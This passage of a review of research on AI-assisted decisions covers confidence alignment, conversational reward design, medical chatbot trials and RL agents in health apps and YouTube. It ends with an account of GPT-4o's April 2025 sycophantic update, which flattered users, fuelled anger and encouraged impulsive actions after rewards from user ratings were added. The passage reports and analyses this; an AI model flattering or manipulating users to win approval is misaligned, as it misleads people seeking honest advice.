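Among participants with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong (p = 0.04 for both). For example, someone may correctly learn from an explanation that running is intense, then choose running for a person who wanted to become flexible. This finding goes against the common assumption that people follow wrong advice because they don't think about it. The evidence is fairly weak, because a test across all six versions found no significant difference in learning.

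Choosing λ also means deciding whose interests matter. An employer may want correct answers today, while a trainee may accept more mistakes to become competent. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should set the objective themselves, and that the system should protect users' data, such as their need for cognition, from their managers.

### When two confidence levels conflict

Most systems that can't verify their advice show a confidence value with it and let the person decide. Engineers usually try to make this value *calibrated*, so that, for example, the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases with a value of 70%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that even a perfectly calibrated value can leave a sensible person unable to make the best decisions.

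The problem arises because the person also has a level of confidence. Suppose a doctor and an AI both assess 200 patients, judging whether a treatment will help each one. The table shows how many patients in each group would benefit.

| | AI's estimate is 40% | AI's estimate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 12 of 60 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Doctor is confident | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

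The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients it rates at 40% benefit, as do 60 of the 100 it rates at 60%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because 53% of patients benefit when she is confident (48 of 90), compared with 47% when she is doubtful (52 of 110). But when she is confident, patients rated at 40% are more likely to benefit than those rated at 60%, so to make the best decisions she would have to be more willing to treat at the lower rating.

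Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person who treats a patient at one pair of confidence levels will also treat any patient for whom both levels are at least as high. Here, the best rule that fits this assumption is to treat everyone except the patients in the top left cell, which is the right decision for 136 of the 200 patients. Treating only the two groups in which most patients benefit would be right for 146, but it violates the assumption.

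The two confidence levels are *aligned* if the outcome never becomes less likely when one or both of them rise. The *maximum alignment error* is the largest violation of this rule. In the table it is 0.4, because when the AI's estimate is 60%, 80% of patients benefit if the doctor is doubtful but only 40% do if she is confident. If the error is zero, alignment is perfect and a sensible person can reach the best decisions. Alignment in this sense concerns how two sources of information fit together, not whether the AI shares the doctor's goals.

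*Multicalibration* can correct the problem by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would show the doctor 20% or 80% when she was doubtful and 70% or 40% when she was confident. She could then treat whenever the number was above 50% and be right for 146 patients. She has to report her confidence before she sees the AI's estimate, and the system needs records of how her earlier confidence matched the outcomes.

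### The card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether alignment matters in practice. They recruited 703 people for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the picked card and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's estimate and could change their guess. A correct final guess earned a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

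Three groups had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards each group saw. The first group saw a fair sample. The second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's estimate, and the third saw one skewed the other way. For example, if a pile held more red cards than the AI's estimate suggested, each black card was four times as likely as each red card to appear in the third group's sample. People in this group therefore tended to be less confident in red when the AI was underestimating it.

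A fourth group saw the same misleading samples as the third, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's estimates by multicalibration. They used data from 302 of the 703 participants to make this adjustment. They also excluded 61 people who failed attention checks, which left 340 for the comparison between the groups.

| Group | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 |
| Sample exaggerates the difference from the AI's estimate | 0.10 |
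| Misleading sample | 0.20 |
| Misleading sample, adjusted AI | 0.12 |

The researchers counted a guess as right if it named the colour of most cards in the pile, whichever card the game had picked. Among participants who started with the wrong colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the right one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third group. Among participants who started with the right colour, those in the two better-aligned groups kept it one or two points less often.

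Alignment can't account for all of these differences, because the groups had seen different cards. An AI can help correct a wrong guess only if its estimate favours the other colour, and this happened in more kinds of situation in the better-aligned groups. The fourth group is a cleaner test because it differed from the third only in the AI's estimates. Its final guesses were right about two percentage points more often than the third group's, both when participants' first guesses were right and when they were wrong. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong.

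The experiment therefore supports a small benefit from adjusting the AI, but doesn't show how much of the larger difference comes from alignment. The mathematical limit on a rational player's accuracy hardly differed between the groups, so it can't explain the larger difference either. Participants also had an inaccurate picture of the assistant. According to the published version of the study, the researchers told them the AI saw every card but might make unknown errors, although its estimates carried only about as much information as 13 cards.

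*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) uses a similar term for a different idea, that people's confidence in their own judgement may move towards an AI's once they start working with it. If that happens, an adjustment based on their earlier confidence could become outdated.

### Learning when to trust advice

Few people know from the start how to combine an AI's confidence with their own. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) calculates how alignment affects the difficulty of learning this from experience. It measures difficulty by *regret*, the total value lost over a series of decisions compared with following the best rule from the start.

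Suppose people have |H| levels of confidence, the AI has |B| levels, and the person makes T decisions. Without alignment, the regret in the hardest cases grows at least as fast as

√(|H| × |B| × T)

With perfect alignment, a simple learning algorithm can keep it from growing faster than

√(|H| × T × log T)

In the card game, participants' confidence had four levels in the analysis and the AI's had 13 in the mathematical model, so a learner without alignment would have to study 52 combinations separately. With alignment, the learner needs only four thresholds, one for each level of the person's confidence, however many levels the AI's confidence has. Someone who has learned that an estimate of 60% is high enough to act on doesn't need to learn the same thing again for 70% and 80%.

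The researchers then ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and from four tasks in an earlier study by Vodrahalli and colleagues. In those tasks, 471 people judged the period of a painting, whether a text was sarcastic, which city a photo showed, and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Although alignment was never perfect, algorithms that looked for thresholds learned with less regret in every task except the income one, where a threshold rule did not fit because the outcome did not become steadily more likely as the AI's confidence rose.

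These results show that aligned advice is easier to learn from, but the learners were algorithms, and people may forget earlier cases or give too much weight to one bad experience. The theory also assumes that the person finds out the correct answer after every decision. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the customer would have repaid it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave such cases to future research.

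### Rewarding a reply for what follows

The AI in the card game helped by giving a single number, but in a conversation the person first has to explain what they need, and a good assistant may have to ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues objected that ordinary RLHF often discourages such questions by scoring one reply at a time. Judged on its own, a draft looks more helpful than a question, even if the question would lead to a better draft.

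*CollabLLM* (2025) uses a *multiturn-aware reward*. To score a reply, the method simulates several ways the conversation might continue, rates each whole conversation by how well it serves the user's goal, and averages the ratings. Training then favours replies with higher averages.

For example, suppose a user asks for a text about a trip to Norway, and the model can either write a finished article or ask who will read the text. The user wants a letter to her grandmother, so she has to ask for changes if she gets the article, and three simulated conversations after it score 3, 5 and 4. Three conversations after the question score 7, 6 and 8. The article's reward is 4 and the question's is 7, so the model learns to ask.

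The method depends on how the simulated users continue the conversation. If they answer every question patiently and completely, as the simulated airline customers often did, the model may learn to ask more questions than real people will tolerate. Rewarding an assistant for longer-term results can also increase its incentive to influence users, as in Carroll and colleagues' news app. The multiturn-aware reward limits this risk by scoring conversations against a goal set in advance, although a real user's goal may change.

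With simulated users, the trained model improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the comparison models, and language models rated it 46.3% higher for interactivity. In a trial with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and participants spent 10.4% less time. The training thus had benefits beyond the simulation and, unlike MARLUI's toolbar, saved people time. But the percentages measure different things, so they don't show what share of the simulated gain carried over. Participants in the trial wrote documents, while the simulations also included programming and mathematics. Participants may also have been more satisfied without writing better documents, or finished sooner because they accepted an earlier draft.

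### Medical questions from the public

Satisfaction matters less when the advice concerns a possible emergency. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chat model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used any source they would normally use, such as a search engine. Participants read medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and decided what kind of care to seek.

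| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had enough medical knowledge to name a relevant condition in nearly every case, so most of the failures on that measure came from the conversation. Participants often left out important symptoms. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, sometimes along with wrong ones, but the participant didn't include it in the final answer.

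Without the control group, the low scores might only show that the scenarios were hard for people without medical training. Compared with that group, a chat model gave participants no advantage over their usual sources, though this doesn't show that they would have done better with no source at all.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results did not predict well how people did with each model. Similarly, simulators made the agent's job easier in the tau-bench customer service study.

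Participants acted out someone else's symptoms. A person in pain might describe their own symptoms more fully, or might panic and leave out more. All three models date from 2024. A newer model may ask better questions, but a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show this, since the older models already did well when tested alone. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with people, including a new control group, because search engines have changed too.

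### When users change their criteria

The exercise, card and medical experiments all had fixed correct answers. In many other tasks, people work out what they want only after seeing what a system produces. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, and it makes a fixed test less useful over time.

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, give the example of a small online community that wants to allow playful insults that a standard filter would block. Suppose its moderator labels 100 messages as acceptable or not, and a filter matches 90 of her labels. After watching the filter at work, she decides that some of the insults hurt newcomers, and she would now label 12 of the messages differently. A new filter that follows her current policy perfectly would match only 88 of the old labels, so a test using those labels would rank it below the old filter.

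Lee and Kahng interviewed five people who build products with language models. The interviewees described a constant cycle of finding unexpected failures, adding a rule to the prompt (the written instructions) and checking a few examples. One had spent two months adjusting prompts and said that "at some point we just had to settle".

In Lee and Kahng's alternative, the user builds the test while revising the instructions. Their system suggests messages for which the current instructions may be unclear and shows how the model handles them. If the user disagrees, she writes a short reason. The system then generates similar messages for her to label, helps her revise the instructions, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. It keeps all the labelled messages so that she can see when a later change breaks an earlier rule.

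In a study with 16 people, participants wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with this system than with a simpler tool. The model's behaviour also matched their intentions better, and they were more satisfied. The larger test sets are weak evidence of a benefit by themselves, because the system generates examples for people to label.

A growing test can also contradict itself if the moderator changes her mind and adds new labels without revising the old ones, because the filter is then scored against two policies at once. She would have to review the older labels whenever she changes her mind, then score both filters on the same updated set. Keeping a dated copy of the earlier labels would also help. If the same filter scores 90 on the old labels and 80 on the new ones, the drop comes entirely from the change in her criteria.

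The copy can't show why she changed her mind. She may have noticed a real problem with the insults, or the filter's decisions may have gradually changed what she considers normal. Her written reasons can help distinguish these explanations, particularly if she rereads the disputed messages some weeks later without seeing what the filter did with them.

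## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or hours, and the researchers chose the task. A deployed agent works with people for weeks or months while they pursue their own goals, so researchers can see whether people still respond to it once the novelty has worn off. Some deployed agents also learn from people who never agreed to teach them. For example, someone who watches a video to the end may be rewarding the program that recommended it without knowing it exists.

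Studies of deployed systems are realistic, but they give researchers less control. Seasons change, people stop using the app, and there is often no comparable group without the agent.

### When to send a message

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day, a learned agent decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's situation. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) designed the agent for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the user takes in the 30 minutes after each decision, so going from 100 steps to 200 raises the reward about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

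An agent that maximised only this immediate reward would probably send too many messages. A suggestion tends to help at once but do harm later, because people get used to messages or tire of them. In an earlier trial, 37 adults received suggestions at random for six weeks, and the suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study.

The agent therefore keeps a running count of recent messages, called the *dosage*. At each decision time it multiplies the old count by 0.95 and adds 1 if the user has received a suggestion since the last decision. The weight of a single message halves in a little under three days. Liao and colleagues don't subtract this burden from the reward. Instead, a higher dosage can raise the bar that the next message has to clear:

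probability of sending = P(benefit now > η)

Here the benefit is how much the message would raise the immediate reward, and η is the estimated loss of future reward from sending a message at the current dosage. The agent represents its uncertainty about the benefit as a probability distribution. Suppose its best estimate is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability that the message is worthwhile is 93% if η is zero, but 31% if η has risen to 0.4 after several days of frequent messages. *Thompson sampling* means choosing an action with the probability that it is the best one.

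The designers also keep the probability of sending a message between a fixed minimum and 80%, so the agent never becomes completely predictable. (It sends nothing when the phone's sensors suggest that the user is driving.) This randomness lets the agent detect when a user's habits change. Randomising each decision also lets researchers compare what people did after similar moments with and without a message, in what is called a *micro-randomised trial*.

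Many things besides messages make people walk, and the agent can't model them all. It therefore compares each decision to send or not with the probability of sending at that moment. This keeps the estimated effect of a message unbiased even if the agent's model of ordinary walking is wrong, as long as its model of the effect is right.

Micro-randomisation can show whether a suggestion leads to more steps in the next half hour, but not whether people who have the app for a year end up more active than people without it. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for the second HeartSteps trial, describes a year-long study in which every participant gets the app. Combining several trials doesn't easily answer that longer-term question either. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the users, the technology and the messages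 have all changed across the four HeartSteps deployments.

### A toothbrush and an unreliable server

Oralytics uses a similar method to encourage toothbrushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each took part for 70 days. Sensors in their electric toothbrushes recorded how they brushed. Before each patient's usual morning and evening brushing times, the agent decided whether to send a prompt.

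In this system, the reward does include the burden. The reward is the quality of the brushing, measured in seconds, adjusted for the prompt's estimated effect on later brushing. If a prompt adds 10 seconds tonight but makes later prompts less effective, reducing later brushing by 12 seconds, the agent does better to send nothing.

Because each patient provided only 140 decisions, the agent learned a single rule from everyone's data and updated it every Sunday. After the trial, the researchers built simulated patients from the recordings and compared this shared rule with a separate rule for each person. The shared rule led to an average of 69.7 seconds and the separate rules to 69.4. Trella and colleagues conclude that sharing was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds would hardly affect dental health.

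The trial also had problems that rarely come up in a laboratory. The server that ran the agent went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 patients in November and 24 in January. Every morning the system had been producing a schedule for the rest of the 70 days, so during the outages the phones followed the last schedule they had received. The team had chosen this fallback in advance. Improvised changes to the agent during the trial would have made it impossible to say exactly what the trial had tested. Another fault made the data from seven patients unusable.

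### Personalisation or luck?

An agent that acts partly at random can seem to have learned something about a person when it hasn't. Suppose a HeartSteps user walks a lot after the first few messages because she happens to have a busy week. The agent raises its estimate of how much messages help her, and a graph of its estimates will look as if the agent has learned what she needs.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this and applied it to 90 days of data from 91 HeartSteps users:

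1. They scored how personalised the agent's estimates looked for each user. One score was the share of the time that the agent expected a message to be worth sending. A user stood out if this share was at least 90% or at most 10%.
2. They fitted a model of each user's step counts to the recorded data, then set the effect of messages in the model to zero.
3. They ran the same learning algorithm 500 times on these simulated users, for whom messages made no difference.
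4. They compared the real scores with the simulated ones. A real score that almost never occurs in the simulations is unlikely to be luck.

Of the 63 users with enough data for this score, 18 stood out. But about 20% of the simulated trials had at least as extreme a count, so this count alone is no evidence of learning. The researchers then split the 18 users by direction. The agent almost always predicted that messages would help 17 of them and almost never predicted that messages would help the other one. No simulated trial had as many users in the first group or as few in the second. This suggests that the agent had correctly learned that messages help many users. However, an agent could follow the rule "messages usually help" without learning anything about individual users.

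A second score, closer to what most people would call personalisation, measures whether the agent's estimate for the same user depends on their situation. For 39 of 60 users, the estimate consistently depended on how steady their walking had been at that time of day over the past week, and messages mostly seemed to help more when it had been steady. For 7 of 12 users, it depended on whether they were at home or work or somewhere else. Both counts were far higher than in the simulations. The designers had also expected messages to work differently for people who used the app a lot, but the estimate consistently depended on app use for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than chance would produce. This gives them a reason to redefine the measure of app use before the next trial.

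Trella and colleagues applied the same kind of test to 16 situations in the toothbrushing trial. The agent learned to expect a benefit from an evening prompt for someone who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts lately and hadn't opened the app the day before. It learned the opposite about a morning prompt for someone who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Neither result seemed due to chance. In a third situation, the agent's estimate rose steadily during the trial and looked convincing on a graph, but simulations without any real effect produced the same pattern. With 16 situations tested, one might also pass by chance.

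These tests examine what the agents learned, not how much more people walked or brushed as a result. Trella and colleagues leave that question to the trial's main analysis.

### Four groups of Fitbit users

To measure the benefit of learning, a trial needs some people who get no messages and others who get messages that aren't tailored to them. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, a Google trial with users of its Fitbit activity trackers that included both. The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 people to four groups for 60 days. One group got no extra messages. The other three got one message a day from the same collection, which covered six themes, such as planning and the benefits of exercise.

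In the random group, a program picked the theme and the time of day at random. In the survey group, it used fixed rules based on what people had said at the start about their obstacles to exercise. In the last group, a learned agent chose. Its reward was the relative change in the person's steps over the 24 hours after the message, compared with the month before the trial. The table shows average steps per day.

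| Group | Before | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Survey | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Learned agent | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

People with the learned agent walked 676 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial, but people without messages also walked 390 more. Without this control group, the agent might have been credited with the full increase of 676 steps. People may have joined the trial because they already wanted to exercise more, and it started between February and June, when the weather in much of the United States gets better for walking.

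In the first month, the learned agent's group gained 218 steps more than the random group (p = 0.005), which is good evidence that choosing the messages helped at first. By the second month the difference was 147 steps and no longer statistically significant. The trial's planned main analysis consisted of four comparisons for the second month, and none was significant. The abstract instead highlights a significant gain of 210 steps over the group without messages and describes it as part of the planned main analysis, although the methods section doesn't list that comparison. Comparing against a group without messages also can't separate the benefit of choosing messages well from the benefit of getting any message.

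Other details make the size of the effect uncertain. Only 57% of participants had enough data for the analysis, 59% in the learned agent's group and 55% in the group without messages. If people who had lost interest were more likely to stop wearing their trackers, the results describe the more motivated participants. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often the agent picked a message at random, either 20% to 30% of the time or 70% to 80%. If the higher figures are right, most of the agent's choices in the trial were random and not based on what it had learned.

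### Recommenders and watch time

Participants in the health trials had agreed to take part and shared the agent's goal, at least in general terms, whereas recommender systems learn from people who came to watch a video.

Some recommenders don't use reinforcement learning. One kind predicts how likely a person is to click on each item, or how long they will watch it, and shows the items with the highest predictions. It learns from behaviour but doesn't account for how the items it shows today affect tomorrow's visit. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can account for this by maximising total reward over several visits. Evidence that a feed based on click predictions has harmed its users is therefore not evidence about reinforcement learning, although both kinds of recommender can favour whatever keeps people watching.

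*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube that compared two ways of scoring videos. The existing system used expected immediate engagement. The new one added up expected engagement over several days, giving less weight to later engagement. Suppose one video leads to 10 minutes of watching today and no visit tomorrow, while another leads to 6 minutes on each day. The existing system would score the first video higher. If engagement loses 10% of its value per day, the new system would score the second higher, at 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4 minutes compared with 10.

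A recommender usually learns from records of what an earlier system showed, and those records are biased towards the earlier system's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the earlier system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that does not correct for this bias chooses the two middle items most often, about 14% of the time each, and the best item only 5% of the time. Giving more weight to rewards from items that the earlier system rarely showed corrects the bias, and the learner then finds the best item.

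The survey also collects results from live tests of this correction and related changes on YouTube. The changes affected watch time by less than one percent. Each test compared a new version with the one before it, so the effects can't be added together, and the tests covered only one component of YouTube's recommender. On a site with around a billion users, even a change this small can add up to a lot of watching, but it shows very little about what the recommender does for any one user.

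Watch time also can't show whether people are getting what they want. Someone who enjoys an hour of videos and someone who regrets it produce the same reward. Adding up engagement over several days helps if people stay away from a site that has wasted their time, but people also return out of habit. A longer horizon may make the problem worse if the recommender can change its users' tastes, as in the hypothetical news app.

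### What people say and what they do

PEARL's survey group tested one possible remedy, asking people what they want and following their answers, and the results are discouraging. The group's exercise messages addressed the obstacles people had named, but led to no more walking than random messages. In a survey at the end of the study, 24% of respondents in this group rated the messages well for customisation and relevance, compared with 27% in the random group and 37% in the learned agent's group.

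People could also rate each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rules for the survey group led to many messages about physical opportunity, which covers obstacles in a person's surroundings, but this theme got the lowest approval, at 79%. Messages about ability got 90%, and the learned agent sent more of these than chance would have produced. In this case, behaviour and on-the-spot ratings agreed with each other better than either did with the initial survey. Perhaps people don't know what stops them from exercising, or perhaps they know but a message can't fix it.

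Favourable ratings can include a good deal of general goodwill. In the group that received no messages, 11% of final-survey respondents still rated the messages' customisation favourably, and 49% said they would recommend the messages to friends. These respondents may have been thinking of Fitbit's ordinary notifications.

The effect of a thumbs-up also depends on where it enters the system. In PEARL, ratings were part of the agent's state and had little influence on its choices. The reward was based on steps, so a message that people liked but that didn't get them walking brought no reward. If ratings are part of the reward, the agent is also trained to get people to press the button.

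### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

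During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its other changes included fresher data and a different use of the model's memory of earlier conversations.

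Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably strengthened the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. As a made-up example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses when the weight of the ratings passes one third, so several small adjustments could add up to a sudden difference in behaviour.

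OpenAI tested the model before releasing it. The results of the automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also compared the new model with the old one in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and patterns of use, and the results were positive. If the explanation is right, this was predictable, because a model that has learned to win users' approval should do well in a test that measures it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

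The problem became clear after two days of wider use. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider trying some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates.

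OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The change could help if people come to regret being flattered. But they may also come to like it, so long-term ratings still need an independent check on whether the advice was good.

The episode is important evidence because it happened in a product people used for personal advice and resembles the manipulation that Williams, Carroll and colleagues had found with simulated users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no weights, test scores or figures for how often the model flattered people. Measuring how much the ratings contributed would require training the same model with and without them, which outsiders can't do.

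The account is most believable where it embarrasses the company, as when the company admits that it overrode its testers' doubts. Readers have to trust the company on the rest. Google also tested its own product in PEARL, but it published each group's averages and the list of planned comparisons, so readers can see that the main result was weaker than the abstract suggests.
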